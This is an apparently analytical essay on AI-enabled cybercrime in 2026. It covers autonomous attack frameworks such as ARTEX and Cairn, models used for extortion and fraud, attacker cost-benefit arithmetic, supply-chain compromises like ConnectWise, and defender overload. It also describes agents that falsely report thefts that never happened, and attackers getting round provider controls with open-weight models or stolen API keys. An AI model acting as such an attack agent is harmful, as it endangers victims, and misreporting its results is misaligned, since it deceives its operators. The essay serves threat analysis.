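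Over the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who carried out the study for Anthropic, accept in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that better detection may have contributed to the rise. But they also found that users were asking for slightly more help with work inside a victim's network and less with preparation, which suggests that some of the rise was real. Their risk score combines what is known about the user, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm, but it does not estimate whether an attack succeeded.

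Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. Their data cannot establish this, because they studied only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned, chosen for having enough detail to analyse. The data also exclude people who used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines. That is a large gap, since the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common choice on attackers' ARTEX installations.

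State services are at the other end of the scale. In November, Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools. Four were Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which Microsoft places in China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, which it links to North Korea. The other two were Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, and Storm-3358. Infosecurity Magazine places Storm-3358 among the Chinese groups, but Freedom Bunker reports that Microsoft tracks it as a Cambodia-based group that attacks banks for money.

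Salt Typhoon is a well-resourced group. By December 2024, long before ARTEX existed, it had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted calls and messages. When such a group adopts ARTEX, the count of known users rises but the harm may not, because the group could probably have done the same damage with its old tools. ARTEX makes a much greater difference to the harm a novice can do. To estimate how much harm a tool adds, one therefore needs to know what its users could do without it as well as who they are.

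### Which stages ran without people

Two Google reports from autumn 2026 appear to conflict. In September, Google's threat intelligence group had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, the group reported that attackers had found and exploited flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

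The September report did describe a great deal of automation. One attacker, who probably wanted money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and installed a group of agents there. In under six hours, the attacker used an AI chatbot and some written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login details from other organisations. The agents looked for weak systems, fixed problems as they arose and changed the addresses they worked from. A person made the first break-in and decided how the agents should use it.

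Google's evidence in November came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which analyzed newly released fixes for popular web applications to find the flaws they corrected, then wrote and launched attacks on those flaws. This affects anyone slow to install a fix, because no person has to work out an attack first. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that a note on the server described the system as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the attacker seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

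The two findings are compatible, because finding and exploiting a flaw is only one part of an intrusion. A fully autonomous operation would also have to choose victims, widen its access, take something valuable and turn it into money. By November, agents had done several of these things in separate cases. In Mexico, GPT-4.1 helped to choose the next targets. In another case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to taking data from a victim's cloud account in five minutes.

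People still set the goal in all of these cases, and selling stolen data or laundering money remained largely a human job. If criminals depend on a limited number of people for those tasks, arrests may still have some effect even when break-ins require almost no people.

### Attempts, intrusions and losses

Many of the most striking numbers count attempts rather than successful break-ins. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 used automated password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, producing more than 151,000 failed logins. Microsoft saw no successful logins from this guessing, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The group did gain privileged access in under three hours elsewhere in the wider campaign, but Help Net Security's account mentions this immediately after the password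 guessing, which makes the guessing look successful.

Attempted intrusions can also be misreported as successful ones when one organisation repeats another's findings. According to press accounts of the FBI alert, attackers compromised the software company ConnectWise and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, but Microsoft's figure was for systems they had tried to enter. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reported that most attempts in the campaign failed. Microsoft also cautioned that a successful login did not necessarily mean the attackers had taken any data.

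Some cases involved definite harm. The 15 Argentine medical institutions lost patients' records, and attackers using ARTEX took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Google's November report also described thieves running up bills on other people's AI accounts, in some cases more than $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases $1 million in total. These losses were serious for the victims, but we can't tell from a collection of cases whether intrusions as a whole became more harmful. Investigators started looking for agents in 2026, so they would have found more cases that year even if the actual number had stayed the same.

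CrowdStrike has published several figures that look more like trends. It headlined its 2026 Global Threat Report, which covers 2025, with an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks. In the text of the announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) instead reports that adversaries who use AI increased their activity by 89 per cent. That figure might include groups that use AI to write emails but carry out their break-ins by hand, as well as long-established groups that took up AI during the year.

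In a later announcement about its Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) said that "detection leads" triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by humans. A detection lead is a sign of unusual activity that an analyst ought to check. Many firms now have their own AI agents, and a harmless one that behaves oddly could also trigger a lead. The ratio also doesn't show how many leads agents triggered. If leads from humans grew by 10 per cent and leads from agents by 25 per cent, the ratio would be 2.5 even if agents triggered only one lead in 100.

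In September, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, said the company had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries" in the past 30 days, more than in the whole year before (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Because this figure counts groups, it is more useful for the replacement test than a count of servers. It supports the view that use was spreading fast, though CrowdStrike was presumably looking harder for agents than it had a year earlier. The figure doesn't show how much harm the groups did, since 26 groups might have caused 30 intrusions or 3,000 between them.

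Kurtz made the broadest claim in December, when he said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke notes that nobody had independently verified his figures. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a translated email to an intrusion that agents carried out from start to finish. The attacks CrowdStrike tracks are also not a random sample. Google and the NCSC expect agents' noisy traffic to make them easier to detect. If CrowdStrike notices most attacks by agents but misses many quiet ones by people, its figure will overstate AI's share of all attacks.

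Even an accurate figure for AI's share of attacks would not show whether there were more attacks. Suppose a company tracked 100 attacks in a month last year, ten of which involved AI. If 40 of the other 90 attackers switched to AI, it would now see 50 attacks with AI and 50 without. If nobody switched but AI brought in new attackers, it might see 90 with AI and 90 without. AI's share is half in both cases, but the total is unchanged in the first and 80 per cent higher in the second.

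CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in how people read these figures, since it sells protection against such attacks. Kurtz gave his figures in an interview on a television programme for investors, where he also discussed the company's growing sales. Its quarterly revenue had risen by 28 per cent, and its shares had more than doubled in price since the start of the year. Meyers was speaking at a CrowdStrike conference, to a broadcaster that was a paid media partner of the event, although CrowdStrike had no editorial control. These interests are reasons to ask for definitions and totals before relying on the figures, though they don't make the figures false.

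Another of Kurtz's remarks may be better evidence of harm. He said that demand for incident response, the work of containing and repairing a break-in, was at a high point across the industry, and that customers without a contract had to wait. Firms usually pay for this only when they believe something has gone wrong, so demand should follow real intrusions more closely than alerts do. But demand could also rise if worried firms call in specialists for incidents they would once have ignored.

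According to Google, disclosed software flaws and working attacks on them nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. Defenders therefore had more to deal with, although August may have been an unusual month, and people as well as agents could have been responsible. Counts of published attack code are less reliable now that AI can produce it easily. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out in October, hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one.

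Financial losses are a closer measure of harm, but national totals are imprecise. Cryptocurrency, AI and cyber scams cost Americans almost $21 billion in 2025 by the FBI's count, according to a headline in HSToday's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Target U.S. Critical Infrastructure, Advisory Warns*. That year ended before ARTEX appeared, so the total is only a baseline. It also includes frauds in which nobody breaks into a computer. A comparable total for 2026 won't be available until the year is over.

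Even then, widespread misuse by small operators might barely change the FBI's total. An extra 10,000 break-ins costing $10,000 each would add $100 million, or about half of 1 per cent of the 2025 total. By contrast, CrowdStrike reports that a North Korean group stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in a single operation that year, equal to about 7 per cent of the FBI's total. National losses could therefore fall in a year when thousands more small firms were broken into, because nobody carried out a theft that large.

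Records of ransom payments miss espionage and the quiet theft of passwords, and payments can fall even as attacks increase, because victims refuse to pay. Breach notices often come months after the event, and rules differ on who has to send them. If the number of victims rose in several such records at once, among organisations that had reported in the same way for years, that would be much stronger evidence than a rise in any one record.

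How much of the harm each operator did is even harder to establish. The Vanguard USA reported a CrowdStrike finding that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If each of Censys's 815 distinct-looking installations had a different criminal operator, and every operator except Vapor Panda breached one target in that time, Vapor Panda would account for about 15 per cent of the intrusions. With only 80 criminal operators, its share would be 64 per cent, and stopping that one group would prevent most of the intrusions unless others took over its targets.

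## Which targets become worth attacking when agents are cheap?

If someone stopped Vapor Panda, other operators would take over its targets only if they thought them worth attacking. For an operator who wants money, an attack is worth trying when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the operator makes from a successful attack, and *C* is the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment.

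Suppose a thief could make $2,000 from a small firm's data, and an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success. An attempt then brings in $40 on average. If it takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth making. If an agent can do the same work for $4, the thief gains $36 on average, so the firm becomes a target even though its security, its data and the thief's motives haven't changed.

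Since 49 out of 50 such attempts fail, the thief has to make many to be fairly sure of a profit. Agents attacking 1,000 similar firms would cost $4,000 and bring in about $40,000 from 20 successes. People doing the same work would cost $500,000.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the smallest prize that makes it worthwhile.

| Cost of one attempt | 0.2 per cent chance of success | 2 per cent chance | 8 per cent chance |
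|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $6,250 |
| $50 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $625 |
| $4 | $2,000 | $200 | $50 |

If an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success, cutting its cost from $500 to $4 lowers the break-even value of a target from $25,000 to $200. Organisations worth between $200 and $25,000 to a thief then become worth attacking, and there are probably a great many of them, because small firms far outnumber large ones. A small firm would also find it hard to make attacks on it unprofitable again. Even if a firm worth $2,000 to a thief cut the chance of success from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a thief with a $4 agent would still break even.

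Running unusual software once gave some protection too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* points out that working out how to exploit a flaw costs about the same however many people use the program, so attackers concentrated on widely used programs. If the work costs $20,000, that is 2 cents per user for a program with a million users, but a thief breaking into one firm's own booking system has to recover the whole $20,000 from that firm. The paper predicts that agents will reduce this fixed cost, since they can already find common mistakes in small or badly maintained programs with little human help. Attackers could then get in through specialised web services or the computers built into other equipment, and move on to more valuable systems.

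### Why most people with weak security escaped

Long before attack agents existed, researchers wondered why computer crime was not more common. Many people chose poor passwords and ignored warnings, yet most of them were not harmed in a typical year.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, offers an explanation for why most people never face a targeted attack, however careless they are. Some attacks are scalable, meaning that their cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. A phishing email to a million people costs little more than one to 100,000. Other attacks take some effort for every victim, so they reach far fewer people. To compete with mass attackers, someone who puts effort into each victim has to choose from the few people who are worth much more than average, and must be able to recognise them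 in advance.

Dinei Florêncio and Herley took this further in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), arguing that someone who attacks a whole population can't simply pick out its weakest members and has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. Security experts often assume instead that attackers will find the weakest point in any defence. In the paper's example, a bank customer uses their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name might occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

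Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 uses their dog's name as a bank password, and a thief can take $1,000 from each such account. Trying this on a million people would bring in $1 million, or $1 per person. If finding each name takes half an hour of someone's time and costs $10, the thief spends $10 million and loses $9 million. If a language model can find each name in public posts for 5 cents, the thief spends $50,000 and makes $950,000, even though the passwords are no weaker than before.

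Florêncio and Herley also pointed out that attackers compete with each other. Two thieves can't both empty the same account, so the more people use a profitable method, the less each can expect to make. Cheap agents should increase this competition, especially if thousands of operators run the same framework against the same kinds of site. This may limit how many operators can make a living from agents, but it does little for victims, because the first attacker to reach them can still rob them.

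### Tailored attacks for many victims

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that with large language models, attackers no longer have to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one. Attackers could find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, instead of looking for one well-hidden flaw in a product with millions. They could also tailor their threats. Ordinary ransomware attacks every victim the same way, by locking their files until they pay, whereas a model could read the stolen files and work out what each victim would pay most to keep private.

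In one test, a model searched emails from the energy company Enron without human help and found that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The researchers thought some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected the incentive to use them to grow as models became cheaper.

A criminal was already doing something similar that summer. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) describes one person who, according to Anthropic, used Claude Code for nearly every step of an extortion campaign. The model analysed each victim's financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note based on the stolen data. This avoids one of the difficulties Herley described, because the attacker did not have to know in advance which organisations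 could pay a large ransom. The model could find out after breaking in.

Personalised fraud may benefit even more, since it often requires no break-in. A fraudster once had to choose between sending everyone the same message and spending hours studying one promising victim. Now a model can read someone's public posts and write a message that mentions a real colleague or a recent holiday. AI can also create convincing false identities. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) reports that North Korean workers seeking jobs at foreign companies used Claude Code to invent believable backgrounds, write applications and get help with coding tests, and then relied on it to appear competent at work. But personal details help only if they make victims more likely to respond, and they may work less well once everyone receives such messages. The fraudster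 also still has to get the money past the victim's bank.

### What the attacks cost and earned

The campaigns described in Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) allow a rough test of these arguments. Most of the campaigns were opportunistic attacks for money, in which operators targeted a type of business rather than one chosen organisation.

The iPhone campaign cost $700 to $1,500 and yielded three usable certificates, so the operator would have had to sell them for more than about $230 to $500 each to make a profit. The cost estimate leaves out the operator's own time and any payment for servers.

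AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The agents in this campaign processed about 36 billion tokens, according to IT-Online, which implies a price of 2 to 4 cents per million. That is very cheap but plausible, because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and DeepSeek charges much less for repeated text. The researchers used DeepSeek's official prices, but the true bill may have been higher because Spider's Web reports that the agents also used Kimi models. At $3 per million tokens, the same work would have cost $108,000, or $36,000 for each usable certificate.

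The agents found much more to steal in the campaign against sites trading game accounts. Some servers kept sensitive information in files that anyone could open over the internet, and the agents collected more than 190,000 logins for the game Honor of Kings. In a sample, about 3.3 per cent still worked, which suggests roughly 6,000 live logins in total. Spider's Web does not give the cost of this campaign, but if it cost as much per day as the iPhone campaign, the five days would have come to about $230 to $500, or 4 to 8 cents per live login. Even at 50 cents each, the live logins would have sold for about $3,000 in total.

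In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents reported 230 security findings in four days but stole nothing. The campaign's token count of 167.5 million would imply a total cost of only $3 to $7. That seems too low, because the count averages about 420 tokens for each of the agents' 400,791 messages, and an agent usually reads far more than that before deciding what to do. The two campaigns' tokens were probably counted differently.

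An income of zero doesn't prove that such campaigns can't be profitable. If each of the 292 objectives had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an operator would still earn nothing about one time in 20. If a success brought in $10,000 on average, each objective would be worth $100 on average. But the attempts weren't independent, because the same agents kept making the same mistakes. The lack of income could therefore mean either that the method was hopeless or that correcting one mistake would make many of the attempts succeed.

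A larger campaign came to light because its operator had left a system exposed. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes a person who used Cairn, an open-source AI problem-solving platform that its author says was not meant for hacking. The operator gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From 25 September 2026, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

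Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched the attacks, estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000. That is about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites attacked and $50 per breach, with a success rate of roughly 8 per cent. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the agents spent an average of 23 hours on each site before breaking in or moving on. This adds up to about 27,600 hours, or some 15 years of full-time work for one person, at about 18 cents an hour. Reuters gives the 23 hours only for successful intrusions, in which case the total was probably smaller. Hiring people to work this persistently would have been expensive. At $22 an hour, 23 hours of work would cost about $500, though an expert would charge more and might give up on a difficult site much sooner.

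The $50 figure fits fairly well with an intrusion by Vapor Panda. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $27 to $58 at the price implied by the iPhone campaign. Other agents and a second AI model would have added to the cost. But $50 is unlikely to be typical. Fagerland found about two dozen Cairn installations in malicious use, and the operator behind the $50 figure was the most prolific. Others may have spent just as much per site and broken into very few.

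The successful break-ins also support the prediction that agents would expose neglected systems. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the attack on it hit a separate site containing only product support information. The Cummins site belonged to an outside supplier. At another large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and discovered a control panel with a subtle flaw. A human attacker could have done the same, but only after deciding that the company was worth many more hours of work.

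### What agents have not made cheap

Breaking into an online shop does not by itself earn an attacker money. The Cairn operator apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later, and nobody has established how much data, if any, the agents took. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, but CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine. Some of the group's activity could have gone undetected, and it may have wanted information instead of money.

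Turning access into money has its own cost, so a fuller version of the attacker's condition is

*p* × (*V* − *M*) > *C*

where *M* is the cost of making money from each successful break-in. Suppose the thief in the first example has to spend $1,900 on finding a buyer, moving the money and paying accomplices. A success is then worth only $100, and an attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success is worth $2, which is less than the $4 it costs. If *M* is greater than *V*, the firm isn't worth robbing even if the break-in is free.

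Time also limits attackers. An attacker who breaks into 100 firms but can rob only ten of them in a month may take nothing from the other 90 for some time. This weakens the conclusion that every firm above the table's threshold will suffer a theft. Attackers will break into many of these firms and then choose the most valuable ones to rob, much as they chose their targets before they had agents.

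Stolen data can also sell for very little. Check Point Research found one criminal offer of 37 million records for $25,000, or less than a tenth of a cent each, and a buyer may have paid less than this asking price. At the same rate, all 190,000 game logins would fetch about $130, which probably wouldn't cover the cost of stealing them. Live logins should be worth more, and agents can check which ones work. But if thousands of operators steal the same kind of data, prices are likely to fall, reducing *V* for all of them.

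Some kinds of theft avoid these problems. In extortion, the victim is also the buyer, and a model can help set the price. Stolen payment card details have an established criminal market, and the Reuters report mentions a campaign in which an attacker used agents to break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. Businesses that hold card details or embarrassing files therefore face more danger from cheap agents than businesses whose data few people would pay for.

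Attackers can make up for failed break-ins by making many cheap attempts, but this works less well when agents falsely report success. Some agents in the cryptocurrency campaign wrongly reported that they had emptied an account, and an agent that makes this mistake may stop trying. Operators may soon correct it, because anyone can check whether money has arrived in a cryptocurrency wallet. Finding buyers and recruiting people to move stolen money looks like a more lasting obstacle.

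Skill is still scarce in some campaigns. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose DeepSeek agent found targets, collected tools and began attacks without human help. Only the attacks that the attacker carried out by hand had confirmed results. The Cairn operator's agents did much better, so human skill may matter less with a better framework or easier targets.

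Access to certain organisations remains expensive too. Check Point Research describes criminal advertisements that offered insiders at banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and telecommunications firms $3,000 to $15,000 for data or access, which is 60 to 300 times the $50 the Cairn operator paid per breach. Criminals would have little reason to offer so much if an agent could reliably get them the same thing for $50.

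Operators also have to pay for the models. A $5,000 campaign is a serious expense for someone with little money if the first sale may be months away. Running an open-weight model on rented computers avoids a provider's controls but can cost far more. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports that one firm paid $13,200 a month to rent four processors, about twice its bill for Claude, and could not beat DeepSeek's own list price. Some attackers avoid paying by stealing the keys that give customers access to commercial models, a growing trade according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026).

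Many operators depend on the same few cheap models, so a change in price affects all of them at once. The common-cause test is meant to detect shared conditions like this. Moderately higher prices, however, would not restore the protection that targets had when attacks were expensive. If tokens cost the Cairn operator ten times as much, an attempt would cost about $42 and a breach about $500. A shop where a thief could make $2,000 would still be worth attacking if turning the breach into money cost less than $1,500.

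### When victims lose more than attackers gain

A break-in costs the victim money whether or not the attacker profits. The firm has to find out what happened, close the way in and check whether anyone took customers' data. Deere took what it called "necessary remediation actions" even though it had no indication that the attacker had reached sensitive information. If each of the 100 companies breached through Cairn spent $10,000 on such work, they would lose $1 million in total, 200 times what the operator spent, even if the operator stole no money.

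In the cryptocurrency campaign, an agent altered a service's app files. A more damaging change could have harmed the service's customers in the same way, without earning the operator anything. Profit is therefore a better guide to which attacks will continue than to how much damage they do.

Unprofitable attackers should eventually give up, but other people may try the same thing before they hear that it does not pay. Many people can afford that mistake when a campaign costs about $1,000, but few could when it took a skilled team months. False reports of success from their agents may even encourage attackers to continue.

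## How can many separate attacks do more harm than their sum?

If attacks don't affect one another, their total harm is the sum of the separate losses, and across many firms that sum changes little from year to year. If each of 10,000 firms has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, 100 firms a year will suffer one on average. If the break-ins are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20, because good and bad luck tend to balance out across firms.

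The offsetting works less well with correlated losses, which tend to strike many victims at the same time because they share a cause. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one firm's yearly loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average. If any two firms' losses have a correlation of *r*, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss across *n* firms is

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

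Here *r*, which is not the *r* used earlier for further intrusions, is 0 for unrelated losses and 1 for losses that always rise and fall together. With 10,000 firms, the standard deviation of the average loss is 1 per cent of that of a single firm's loss when *r* is 0, and about 32 per cent when *r* is 0.1. Adding more firms hardly lowers the 32 per cent figure, because only the (1 − *r*)/*n* part shrinks.

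Even a correlation of 0.1 can concentrate break-ins in a single year. The 10,000 firms would have about that correlation if 1,100 of them suffered a break-in in one year out of 11 and none did in the other ten. Over the 11 years, they would suffer the same number of break-ins as firms with independent losses. Correlation alone therefore bunches harm without adding to it. Bunching matters to insurers, who must be able to pay for the worst year, but total harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms only if each loss is larger when many happen together, or if one attack causes or worsens another.

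### Shared flaws

In 2003, when most of the world's personal computers ran Microsoft Windows, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* that this was a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. They wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in any critical industry.

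Suppose a program has a 10 per cent chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers into every firm using it. If 10,000 firms all use one program, they all suffer a break-in about once a decade, an average of 1,000 firms a year. If they are divided equally among ten such programs with unrelated flaws, the average is still 1,000, but all 10,000 would suffer a break-in in the same year only once in ten billion years. Dividing the firms might even raise the average, since each program would have fewer people checking it, and cheap agents let attackers look for flaws in all ten.

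In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, a flaw shared by many computers led to large losses. Attackers hid a destructive program in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It also collected passwords from infected computers, so it could spread from a machine without the fix to others that had it. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

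But NotPetya was a single operation, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, so it doesn't show what happens when many unconnected operators use the same flaw. The two PHP flaws of October 2026 are a closer example. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), they put every installation that answers web requests at risk. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that the flaws were decades old and that the most advanced AI models had made it much easier to turn them into a working attack.

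Break-ins soon followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports that Check Point found campaigns from 30 October onwards that used the flaws against Check Point's own security gateways, which are meant to keep attackers out. Some of these attacks involved tools for destroying servers. Attackers also exploited the flaws in Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The total harm is unknown, and it may continue for years because many old devices and forgotten websites will never receive the fix.

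Operators might also converge on the same flaws without contacting each other, because many of them use the same few AI models. People who look for bugs to report already converge in this way. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, complains of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". If attackers' agents do the same, hundreds of operators could start exploiting one weakness in the same week. I am inferring this from what bug hunters do, and nobody has yet demonstrated it for attacks.

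### Shared suppliers

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside IT companies that run computers for small and medium-sized firms. Its Cloud Backup product keeps copies of clients' email and files, which requires wide access to each client's Microsoft 365 account. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that a single credential, which attackers obtained in October 2026, worked in the account of every organisation that had granted this access.

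On 15 October, they went through customers' accounts in a fixed order, a few seconds apart. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access at 162 organisations. It later found sign-in attempts at nearly 1,000, more than 300 of them successful. Microsoft counted attempts at more than 2,250, but Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* notes that the number of organisations compromised was uncertain.

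The attackers' failures suggest how much they depended on the shared supplier. Their automated password guessing that month produced no successful logins. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*, Huntress also saw attempts against 16 organisations in fields such as national security and critical minerals, which failed because most of the targets did not use ConnectWise. A firm with strong passwords could still be a victim if it used the affected backup service.

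Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, the China-aligned group that had added ARTEX to its tools. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* reports that ConnectWise's chief executive agreed that such a group appeared to be responsible, while China's embassy in Washington objected to "smears". The case therefore provides little evidence of what low-resourced operators can do.

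Criminals have used the same route, though. In 2021, the ransomware gang REvil broke into 60 direct customers of the software company Kaseya, then hit about 1,500 businesses that depended on them, or about 25 for each customer, according to The Record. In November 2026, unknown attackers misused ScreenConnect, a ConnectWise tool that IT companies use to control clients' computers remotely. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* reports that Huntress detected self-spreading malicious software on at least 288 machines in 48 organisations within 90 minutes. ConnectWise suspected add-ons made by other companies.

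Shared suppliers can increase the average loss as well as making losses happen together, because one theft gives attackers hundreds of victims for little extra work. An attack on a supplier can also make unrelated attacks worse. ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup to keep the intruders out, and customers could not restore data while it was offline. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had reached the stored backups. But if a different criminal had locked a customer's files during the outage, the damage could have been far greater than usual.

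In one customer's account, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator rights and then added credentials, valid until 2028, to two other programs, one of which belonged to Huntress. Cancelling the original stolen credential would not have shut out anyone holding the new ones. ConnectWise can't see inside its customers' accounts, so each customer had to check its own, and a single theft created work for many security staff at once.

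### Overloaded defenders

Attacks do more harm when they come close together than when they are spread out, if the victims need help from the same people. Suppose a team can resolve an average of 100 incidents a week, one at a time. If incidents arrive at random and the work on each varies randomly in length, the mean time from arrival to resolution is 1/(100 − a) weeks, where a is the average number of new incidents a week.

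| New incidents a week | Mean time to resolution | Average number unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (about 8 hours) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (about 34 hours) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |

When incidents rise from 80 to 99 a week, an increase of about a quarter, each takes 20 times as long to resolve. If each incident does damage until the team resolves it, total damage rises about 25-fold. At 100 or more a week, the backlog grows without limit.

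Real teams do better than this because they take the most urgent cases first, work overtime and call in help. Still, a small increase can matter a great deal to a team near its limit. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that if attackers can overwhelm defenders, even minor improvements from research on attack tools become alarming, including those with no scientific novelty.

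False alarms use up capacity too. If 15 of 95 weekly incidents are false alarms but take as long to check as real ones, the 80 real incidents take four times as long to resolve as they would alone. The hundreds of non-working exploits that appeared after the PHP fixes of 21 October took up security staff's time in this way. Meanwhile, ConnectWise's backup service was only starting to return on 22 October, and the NCSC was urging organisations to consider taking offline any PHP system they could not fix immediately. Many IT companies probably faced both problems in the same week, but it is not known how much longer their clients waited as a result.

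Better evidence of overload comes from open-source software maintainers. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has one full-time developer, Daniel Stenberg. Its maintainers received 181 bug reports in 2025, almost as many as in the previous two years combined. They had received another 87 by April 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Головне в Україні's *ШІ перевантажує розробників*.

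Bug reports to QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, rose sharply from about March 2026. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes someone who filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and it was hard to tell without asking a specialist whether the problem was critical. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

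Better reports don't solve the problem. Stenberg said that the reports curl received had become mostly accurate and kept growing in number, according to ETN's *Avoimen koodin kehittäjillä uusi ongelma*. About 15 or 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and roughly another third described other real bugs. Attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix, so these reports should make curl safer in the long run. But someone has to write the fixes, and a genuine report takes more work than one a maintainer can quickly dismiss.

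Most people who send bug reports presumably want to help or to earn a reward, but their reports can still help attackers if reading about harmless flaws delays maintainers in fixing a dangerous one. The security researcher Shubham Shah, cited by Help Net Security, says that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and fix real flaws. The overload is well documented, but its link to additional break-ins is so far only inferred.

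### Stolen passwords and stolen AI access

One intrusion can provide the means for the next. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* relays Amazon's account of a campaign that ran for about a month from 3 October 2026. ARTEX agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, stole their API keys and checked that the keys worked. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use an AI model and charge it to the customer's account. The stolen keys went into a shared pool, which paid for the AI models that the agents used to look for more keys.

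Such a scheme grows only if the thieves get more use from each key than they spend finding it. Suppose finding a working key takes $50 worth of AI use. If the owner cancels a stolen key after the thieves have used $100 worth, that key covers the search for two more. If the owner cancels it after $25 worth, it takes two keys to fund the search for one, and the scheme dies out unless somebody puts in money. Amazon called the campaign "self-sustaining", which implies that the keys at least covered the cost of finding them. But its account draws on the agents' own records, and agents in other campaigns had reported thefts that never happened.

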